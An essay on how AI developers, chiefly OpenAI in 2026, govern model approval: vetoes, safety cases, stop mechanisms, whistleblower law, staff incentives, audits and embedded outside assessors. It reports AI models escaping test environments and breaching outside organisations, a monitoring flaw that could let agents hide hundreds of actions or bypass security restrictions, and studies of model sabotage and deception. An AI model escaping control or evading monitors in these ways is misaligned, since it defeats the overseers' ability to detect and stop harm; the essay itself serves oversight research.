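In the structure OpenAI adopted in July, these vetoes may be less independent than they look. If the vice-president is Glaese and the head of safety is Jain, one veto holder works for another. Jain could block a run that Glaese supports, but Glaese would still have a large influence over Jain's career. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presumably doesn't answer to Glaese, so his veto is a more independent check.

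Suppose each of the three would block a dangerous run 40 per cent of the time, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one blocks it is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

If the head of safety always goes along with her manager, the vice-president, there are in effect only two vetoes, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. Adding a fourth leader who also defers to the vice-president would not change that figure.

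The guidelines' provision for a written dissent may help more. According to a Chinese financial news report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), once the training team has finished its safety case, another member of staff looks for gaps in the argument and writes a dissent that includes a separate risk assessment. The training team then has to respond. This applies Dewatripont and Tirole's idea of opposed advocates, and it leaves a written record that a veto holder can't easily claim not to have seen. The dissent's value depends on whether its author reports to a different manager from the training team.

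The guidelines also hold a run's leaders accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to want a strong one. The SSC would be able to see the safety case, and auditors would have enough access to check whether it was true. If someone discovered a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, OpenAI would immediately start a plan to pause every affected run. NASA had no such rule when it let two shuttles fly before its engineers had explained the foam loss on Atlantis.

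OpenAI published these as early guidelines and said it had begun to put them into practice, so they describe what it intends to do more than what it has done. They also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or their release to customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Jasmine Wang, who co-led the safety case programme, was among three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that their dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

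### Reviews at each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI set out safeguards for the stages the September guidelines had omitted. During research, it relies mainly on isolating the model. Before employees can use the model, it tests the model's alignment, then monitors the model closely. Before release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

The middle stage deserves its own approval because employees may then connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and internal systems. A model that behaved well in an isolated environment could still misuse this access, for example by sending a colleague's files to the wrong place. When companies treated release as the important decision, a research manager could have allowed all this without a formal sign-off.

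OpenAI has also changed who can physically stop a model. Its new Control Room, which operates from the company's shared computing infrastructure, can cut off further output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop order. Research teams therefore don't have to build their own off switch, and can't omit it when they are in a hurry. Whoever may use the Control Room has real authority to stop work, provided that they can give the order without asking the researchers' manager.

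Deciding to give the order takes longer. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A dangerous activity could therefore continue for about an hour before anyone has to stop it. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. A research team that paid for monitoring from its own budget would be tempted to monitor less, which financial independence is supposed to prevent.

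Integration probably helped with some of this work, because the research systems had to be redesigned by people who understood them. OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects to the new secure environments first. A separate department could have demanded an off switch, but it would have needed the researchers' help to build a working one.

### Paul Christiano's move to the board committee

OpenAI meanwhile strengthened the bodies outside its research reporting line. On 9 September, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC.

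In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three, but stressed that these were rough personal beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it chose to, for example by improving its safeguards, sharing evidence about risks and slowing development where necessary.

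Christiano's appointment makes the committee less dependent on management's account of the risks, the weakness that Aghion and Tirole identified. He can read a safety case as an expert, and he doesn't owe his position to Chen or Glaese. He can ask whether the test prompts were new, and he is likely to notice if the answer is evasive. But he is one member of a committee that depends on others for information, and he can't assess evidence that the committee doesn't receive.

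Eleven days after Christiano's announcement, a model escaped and OpenAI stopped training. A week later, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra became public. Nothing on the record connects Christiano to either decision, and the safety staff, the chief executive or the company's lawyers could each have been responsible. If he did influence the decisions, that would be evidence for appointing people like him at least as much as for having a board committee.

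He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and asked people to judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. By that standard, his presence on the committee doesn't show whether those practices are good or bad.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's rivals organise approval differently, but they have had similar incidents. Frenkel and colleagues reported that by late September, Google, Meta and Anthropic had each disclosed that advanced models had escaped from testing environments and attacked other systems without the company's knowledge. Four companies with different approval chains had the same kind of failure, which suggests that how they ran their tests mattered more than how they were organised, though four companies are too few to establish this.

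Anthropic has given the fullest account of the three. On 30 July it disclosed that two named Claude models and an internal one had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came after OpenAI's own, so a competitor's embarrassment may have prompted the search. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the breaches for months, so a better reporting line for its checkers would have made no difference until someone examined the records.

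Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and that the company said it had decided this independently of any safety incident. If that is right, the delay is the kind of quiet decision that reveals most about a company's own judgement, but the claim is Anthropic's, made when the leading developers were publicly comparing their records on caution.

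In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He suggested that the delay showed a company could restrain itself, implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The delay may well have been sensible, but Meta's published framework leaves such decisions to an unnamed leadership team. Here too, outsiders can't tell whether a checker forced the delay, or whether Zuckerberg chose it and could as easily have chosen otherwise.

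Google's councils can refuse approval, but in a case like this that power would matter only if a council had to approve the test itself. A council that first sees a model when its safety case is ready cannot influence how researchers isolated the model several months earlier.

### California's lawsuit and other pressures

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to ITPro, he blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. No court has ruled on these claims. The number depends heavily on what counts as an incident, since Frenkel and colleagues described about a dozen in September, including attempted break-ins and cases in which a model made up data.

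In its public account of the same period, OpenAI instead presents the breach as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. It describes its training pause as a choice that put it at a competitive disadvantage when it couldn't know whether other companies were being as careful. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can accept real losses in September to fix a problem that its executives had declined to fix in the spring.

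The lawsuit came after the pauses, so it can't have caused them, but fear of a lawsuit might have. By July, 42 state attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI over advertising, user data and its internal policies, and the company had confidentially filed to go public. This gave executives financial reasons to avoid another incident, which could have made them more cautious without any change in reporting lines. OpenAI also faced pressure from its staff, 394 of whom signed a petition to pace the development of advanced AI, according to Korbak and colleagues. If the merged safety teams won arguments in September, pressure from staff and the attorneys general may be the reason.

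The merged structure will face a harder test when this attention fades, for example if only an internal checker finds a moderate problem in a model with a fixed launch date. The company may never tell the public about such a case. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce, one of the four outside assessors, plans a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions. If the lawsuit reaches the stage at which both sides must hand over documents, California could also ask for the warnings that employees sent, the replies they received and the names of the people who approved the tests.

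## Pay, careers and protection for staff who find problems

Employees who send such warnings may put their own money and careers at risk. Suppose, six days before the launch in the invented case, a member of the evaluation team realises that the builders retested their repair on prompts they had already seen. Reporting this may delay the launch, and probably nothing will happen to her if she keeps quiet. How much she risks by reporting it depends on how the company pays her, who decides her next promotion and how easily the company can dismiss her. AI companies publish little about any of these.

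### What a safety employee has to lose

In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $550,000 a year plus equity (shares, or rights to shares), according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The person hired would work in the company's Safety Systems organisation, running tests for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or a restricted release. A fixed salary doesn't depend on a launch date, which suits work that is hard to measure. But the advertised figures exclude the size of the equity award and any bonus, so we can't tell how much of the total pay depends on commercial success.

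Equity gives safety staff mixed incentives. Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million in shares outright and holds another $1 million in shares that she will lose if she leaves within a year. A delay that lowers the share price by 1 per cent would cost her $20,000. But if releasing the model carries a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would cut the price by 30 per cent, her expected loss from the release is $12,000, which offsets much of the cost of waiting. A share sale next month would weaken that offset, because she could sell the first million before any disaster happened, reducing her expected loss from the release to $6,000. OpenAI's staff may soon be in this position, since the company has confidentially filed to go public.

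The threat of dismissal could matter more than the share price. If reporting a problem adds 5 percentage points to her chance of losing her job within the year, her expected loss is $50,000 in shares. With these invented figures, a company could probably do more to encourage candour by protecting her job than by adjusting her bonus.

Outsiders know less about promotion. OpenAI reassigned an earlier head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng then oversaw the work, until Weng left the company and Quiñonero Candela moved to lead recruiting. SiliconANGLE's account gives no sign that anyone's findings caused these moves, but an ambitious employee could reasonably wonder whether the job helps a career. OpenAI's September guidelines would count a safety case in the performance reviews of the people who lead a training run. Equal credit for finding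 flaws in the safety case would give staff a career reason to look for them.

An employee's standing among colleagues is rarely documented. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face breach failed to persuade them, but there is no record of whether they also lost goodwill. The best evidence about standing is testimony from former employees.

### David Robinson's resignation

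David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the start of October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. Mint reported that, in an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting between launches without enough care and that its approach to safety began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arose.

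Robinson's main complaint was about culture. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, he argued that people needed to look deeper than specific rules or new laws. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely or nuclear reactors run without melting down. He wanted AI companies to draw on that expertise, and to plan slowly and with enough redundancy that one human error could not cause a disaster. He also wanted scientists to work out how to ensure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds them.

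This criticism is credible because Robinson helped write the rules he found insufficient. His testimony is strongest on what he saw himself, such as his colleagues' backgrounds and the pace of launches. It can't show how many colleagues agreed with him, because satisfied employees rarely publish essays about their employer.

OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The pauses of August and September support that claim but don't address Robinson's point about expertise. Joshua Achiam, who had worked with Robinson, accepted that point. He called the core of the critique "substantial and correct", but thought that practices good enough for the models of 2025 had since become inadequate.

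The resignation also revived an argument about *iterative deployment*, the policy of releasing models step by step and learning from their use. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, regretted helping to spread the idea. He still thought companies should learn from experience what they could not learn any other way, but he objected to releasing models with known flaws when this sped up shipping and taught nobody anything. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called the policy a massive success and argued that if going much further had become too dangerous, people had learned this through iterative deployment.

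The evaluator's finding matters much less to a company that expects to fix problems after release. Her manager could sincerely thank her, add the fault to a list and still launch on time.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on *monitorability*, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning from the notes it writes as it works. Wang, who worked on safety cases, had called publicly for slower AI development.

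The two sides agree on much of the sequence. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. About a week later the company called them to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* carried this account from the Wall Street Journal.

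OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reasons. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Greenblatt was helping METR analyse the records. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He replied that talking to METR was his job, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Balesni had shared with Greenblatt a proposal that companies avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni said he had permission to discuss it and had first removed company secrets.

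OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak and colleagues wrote that she had asked the IT department to remove the access, but it failed to do so. They wrote that she later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the inbox. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

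OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. In a statement printed by Financial Express, it said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

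There are reasons to take OpenAI's position seriously. A company can't let each employee decide which secrets to share. Korbak called disappearing messages basic security practice, but they also make it impossible to check afterwards that a conversation was innocent. OpenAI also had reason to worry about spying, because the authorities had arrested a man weeks earlier for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms. And if it were dismissing people simply for open disagreement, it could have dismissed any of the 394 people who signed the petition on pacing AI.

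The researchers' account is also plausible. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He later said part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Without the company's evidence, outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is true, or whether more than one is.

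The reporting line may have made the disagreement harder to settle. Mia Glaese, who is responsible for both research and safety, wanted to keep outside investigators from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were reasonable, but an employee in Korbak's position had to argue for an outsider's access with an executive who also had research secrets to protect.

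The dismissals may frighten other employees whatever the reasons for them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to speak to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but it would be surprising if nobody felt that way. Wang worried that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really happening. An outside lawyer could review the whole file and report whether the evidence supported the dismissals, which could reassure employees without revealing any secrets.

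Clear rules on what staff may share would also help. When Anthropic agreed to give METR employee-like access, it told staff that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model design, so employees have a better idea of what they may discuss. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for similar rules in a letter, and in a staff memo a research leader "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

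OpenAI had been through similar disputes before. In April 2024, it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026, it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. These disputed cases don't prove retaliation, but each gives other employees more reason to hesitate before raising a concern.

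### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

Leaving OpenAI used to carry a financial risk. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he could keep nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned only if he signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. He refused and expected to lose the money. OpenAI dropped the condition after press coverage.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

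California's SB 53 now forbids AI developers from using contracts that stop certain employees from reporting grave dangers to the authorities. This would not fully solve Kokotajlo's problem, because he wanted to warn the public, and the law doesn't list the public among those an employee may safely report to.

### Legal protection for employees who report a danger

The table sets out the main routes in California and the leading federal proposal. The details of SB 53 come from the text published by FindLaw and from LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

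| Route | Who may report | To whom | About what | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ban on retaliation | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similarly covered colleague with power to investigate | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A lawsuit, a court order against the retaliation, and legal fees |
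| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Any breach of the law, including SB 53 | A lawsuit, and a state fine of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53, anonymous channel at large developers | The same employees as in the first row | The company, whose officers and directors see the reports every quarter | The same subjects as in the first row | Monthly updates on what the company has done |
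| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, not yet law) | Current and former employees, and contractors | The company or the government | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a serious danger | Protection from retaliation, with six years to file a claim |

A "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, the incident must also involve an AI model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI objects that this seems to leave out a risk of 49 deaths, and notes that New York protects people who report a significant danger to even one person.

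The evaluator in the invented case is probably covered, because her job is to assess whether the model helps people spread pathogens. Her manager is also someone she can report to under the law, so she could email them that the retest is worthless. But she still needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, and a court might not accept a flawed retest as enough. Her claim would be simpler if the company's published safety framework promised to test every repair on fresh prompts, because breaking that promise would violate SB 53. A more precise framework therefore gives staff more protection.

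If a company dismissed an employee who had reported a problem and she sued, she would have to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps employees a good deal, because the company holds most of the documents. When deciding on a temporary order against the company, a judge must also consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from reporting.

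The state's $10,000 fine is much weaker. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its yearly revenue is above $500 million, and a developer with that revenue takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes. LawAI thinks a lawsuit for damages is more likely to deter developers.

Many people who find faults in AI models have less protection or none. Changes to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower provisions, according to a California State Assembly committee paper, although AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and look for weaknesses. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may report to, so it wouldn't clearly protect an employee who gave METR information that her employer considered secret.

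An anonymous channel may also fail to hide who used it. If only four people saw a test result, the company can narrow the source of a report about it to those four. LawAI points out that the law lets an employee use the channel if she acts in good faith, but protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. An employee who made an honest mistake could therefore be unprotected if the company identifies her.

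Companies can provide their own reporting channels, such as the one to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer under its 2025 policy. Such a channel could help an employee whose concern falls below the legal threshold, if it covers doubts about a test as well as broken rules.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would use a broader standard. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet that standard, which federal law has applied to government employees for decades. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, contains its own version.

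Grassley tried in September to pass his bill without a full vote, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses and seem eager to regulate AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but it is unclear which bills they will put first.

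### Rewards for finding faults

These laws limit what evaluators can lose by reporting a fault, but don't give them a reason to look for one. A company can do so through pay and promotion. AI companies seldom publish their pay rules, so outsiders usually can't tell which companies use a particular pay design.

The simplest change is to stop paying safety staff and their managers for meeting launch dates. But a manager could still give an employee who objected a low rating for "teamwork", which can affect their pay. Someone outside the product line could review the ratings of every employee who raised a serious objection and ask the manager to justify any fall. Equity is harder to deal with because its value may rise with a successful launch. A company could pay its final checkers more in cash and less in shares, though this would give them a smaller stake in its long-term health. It is not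 publicly clear whether any AI company does this.

A company could instead give credit for each confirmed fault. A tester could then turn one weakness into ten reports by rewording the prompt, so a separate reviewer should group reports by cause and grade their severity without knowing who filed them. Giving credit per fault also penalizes a careful tester who happens to get a sound model. Planted faults can help correct for this. Suppose the company hides five faults in a practice model. One tester finds four of them but no real faults in her next assignment, while another finds one planted fault and one real one. The first is probably the better tester, but the second would get more credit if only real faults counted. OpenAI's planned reviews of run leaders are related, but they are not known to give credit for each fault.

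A company could also pay staff bounties for finding faults. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered money to outsiders who get around their models' safeguards. Offering it to staff is riskier, because builders know where the weak points are. A builder could tell a friend on the evaluation team about a fault and take half of a $20,000 bounty, or leave a fault in place so that they could claim one. The company could deter this by cutting the builder's bonus by $15,000 for every fault, but then builders would have a reason to hide faults they had found themselves. It is safer to offer smaller bounties and not penalize builders who report their own mistakes. A tester might also hold back a finding until launch week, when it would attract more attention. To discourage this, the company could check the test records and pay in full only if she reported the fault within two days of first seeing it.

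Governments can offer bounties too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays some people who report securities fraud. Grassley's bill would make it less risky to report a danger, but it contains no cash rewards.

A protected testing budget indirectly rewards checkers for finding problems, because it gives them the resources to investigate anything odd. Managers can get around it by relabelling ordinary product tests as safety work, or by providing the promised computing power only after launch. To prevent this, the checkers should control the budget, and the company should count towards it only resources they could use before sign-off. OpenAI pledged computing power to its Superalignment team, but the pledge ended when the team was disbanded. A budget that belonged to the checking function, rather than to a particular team, would better survive a reorganisation.

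An evaluator might care more about promotion than any bonus. A panel from outside the product line could decide promotions, but it would probably ask the builders about working with her, and they might hold a delayed launch against her. The panel could instead judge her on her reports and on how well her results held up when someone else repeated the tests. Builders should still be able to submit written corrections of factual errors, because a careless evaluator can waste weeks of their time. No AI company is publicly known to decide safety promotions this way, though some may do so privately.

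Under deferred pay, the company would hold back part of an approver's bonus for, say, three years and cancel it if a claim she approved turned out to be false. AI companies' equity often vests over several years, but the payout depends on staying at the company and on the share price, not on whether a sign-off was accurate. An approver might keep quiet about a fault she discovers after release to protect her bonus, so she should keep the bonus if she promptly reports the fault herself. Someone outside her reporting line should decide whether the original claim was false. Deferral also gives the company leverage over people who leave, as the exit agreements of 2024 did over Kokotajlo. The contract should list in advance every reason for cancelling the money, and criticising the company should not be one of them.

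## Internal audit and assessors from outside the company

Even with better pay and legal protection, evaluators still work for managers who want to launch. A company can add a check from outside the developers' management chain by creating an internal audit team, asking a second team to review the first team's argument, or bringing in assessors from another organisation. The table shows how internal audit and second-team review usually work, along with the arrangement OpenAI made with four outside organisations in November 2026.

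| | Internal audit | Second team in the company | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the checker | The board or its audit committee | Senior managers | OpenAI picks the organisation and often approves its staff |
| Who pays | The company | The company | Varies; Transluce takes no payment |
| Who can end the work | The board | Senior managers | The pilots are temporary, and OpenAI must agree to any more |
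| What the checker may see | In principle, everything | What managers and the report's writers share | Agreed models, records and staff |
| What the checker may publish | Normally nothing | What the company agrees to release | A report, subject to redaction |
| Power to stop a release | No | Only if company policy grants it | No |

### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2024) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the companies building the most advanced models need an internal audit team that reports to the board. A safety team that tests the company's models would not qualify, because it works for senior management.

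A model can develop dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed, and Schuett thought that developers did not seem to follow established practice for managing such risks. Auditors could find procedures that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. The evaluator in the invented case, who realised six days before launch that the retest was worthless, could then have taken her finding to someone whose career the launch manager didn't control.

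Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with better financial results, stronger internal controls and more success in preventing fraud. These links may exist because well-run companies are more willing to pay for auditors, just as cautious banks may be more willing to promote a risk officer. He found no earlier study of the benefits and limits of internal audit at companies that develop advanced AI.

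In a 2023 survey he led, 86 per cent of 51 experts favoured an internal audit team. They were giving an opinion on a proposal, with few or no examples at AI companies to judge it by. It is also easier to endorse a safeguard that somebody else would have to pay for.

Schuett warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. Managers can capture it without changing the reporting line, because a chief executive who talks to directors every week can play down an audit report they read once a quarter. Finding able auditors may be the hardest problem, because anyone who can tell a good test for bioweapons risk from a poor one could probably get a well-paid job building or testing models.

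### What auditors would examine

Some audits need less of this expertise than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance.

Auditors who examine the model check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities measure real behaviour and whether filters reliably block harmful answers. This kind of audit gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it requires scarce specialists and can delay a release. Its results also go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls, monitoring and the company's response to incidents.

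A governance audit examines release decisions, safety committees, the routes for raising concerns and the power to override them. Gomez and colleagues rate this kind of audit as the cheapest and least disruptive. They also expect its results to stay valid longest, because companies seldom change who has authority over what. OpenAI's repeated reorganisations suggest that this last advantage may be smaller at an AI company.

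A governance audit is well suited to finding out who actually signs off. Suppose a company approved 60 repairs last year, and the builders ran the final retest themselves on 6 of them. An auditor who reads the records of 20 repairs chosen at random has about a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 6. She doesn't need to know machine learning to notice the same name beside the repair and the retest. But if a different person ran the retest on the same old prompts, the paperwork would look right and she might pass it. Only someone who knows why fresh prompts matter would catch that problem.

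The auditor would also probably find the problem after the model's release. Gomez and colleagues report that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between one yearly audit and the next. A company could audit every quarter, order a rapid review after a worrying event, or audit continuously, but any of these would interrupt developers and safety staff more often.

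The company also has to decide whether to hire its own auditors or use an outside firm. Its own staff can handle secrets with less risk of a leak, but outsiders may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour having a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The executive could decide which specialists need the most sensitive material, and let them read it in a secure room or for a limited time.

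Access determines what auditors can find. An auditor in the invented case who saw only policies and organisation charts could learn who was supposed to approve the model. She would need staff interviews, internal test results and technical logs to find out who ran the retest and on which prompts.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' governance as a whole, or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Outside evaluations and security certificates covered narrower technical claims. The EU Code's assurance duty gives signatories a reason to create an internal audit team, but they can meet the duty in other ways.

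### Review by a second team

Auditors mostly examine how a company makes decisions in general. To test a particular safety claim, the company can ask people who did not write the argument for it to look for flaws. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had a separate internal team and METR review its report on sabotage, the risk that its models would covertly act against the company's interests.

These reviewers had different weaknesses. Anthropic's own team knew the company and its models from daily work, but its members depended on Anthropic for their pay and promotion. METR had its own managers but relied on Anthropic for much of its information. Using both reduces the risk that either weakness will decide the result. But two reviews of one report are worth less than two separate investigations, because both reviewers start from the evidence the report's writers selected.

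Outsiders learn most from this kind of review if the company publishes the objections and what it changed in response. If they see only a finished report and two endorsements, they can't tell whether the reviewers asked hard questions before endorsing the argument. The company should therefore keep the draft that the reviewers first saw, so that an auditor can later compare it with the final version.

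Reviewers can also refuse to endorse a model, but the company can still release it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a record of the organisation's model tests, notes that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the model without one in February 2026.

### From testing models to working inside the company

Outside assessors have usually tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's support for independent testing to the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside assessors examined areas such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

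Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late to catch something like the Hugging Face breach. They also reveal little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo therefore called for assessors inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo was already taking steps to become such an assessor, so it stood to gain from this change.

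A pilot at OpenAI supports the argument for access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and another might have let OpenAI's coding agents bypass security restrictions.

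OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose the redactions. The company told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its deployed safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore found the faults, but OpenAI reported on its own repairs, which is also where the invented case went wrong.

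Assessors also need time. In the separate investigation of the Hugging Face breach, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit first spent two days at OpenAI, then made two more visits, for a total of six days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Even with unrestricted access, six days would have been a short time to investigate the conduct of about 1,200 agents.

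### The terms OpenAI agreed in November 2026

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to host independent evaluators with employee-like access. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. One principle would give the company time to fix problems before the assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that the wrong person approved a test, because publishing that would not help attackers.

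OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks and terms vary widely:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some findings |
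| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a public report on released models |

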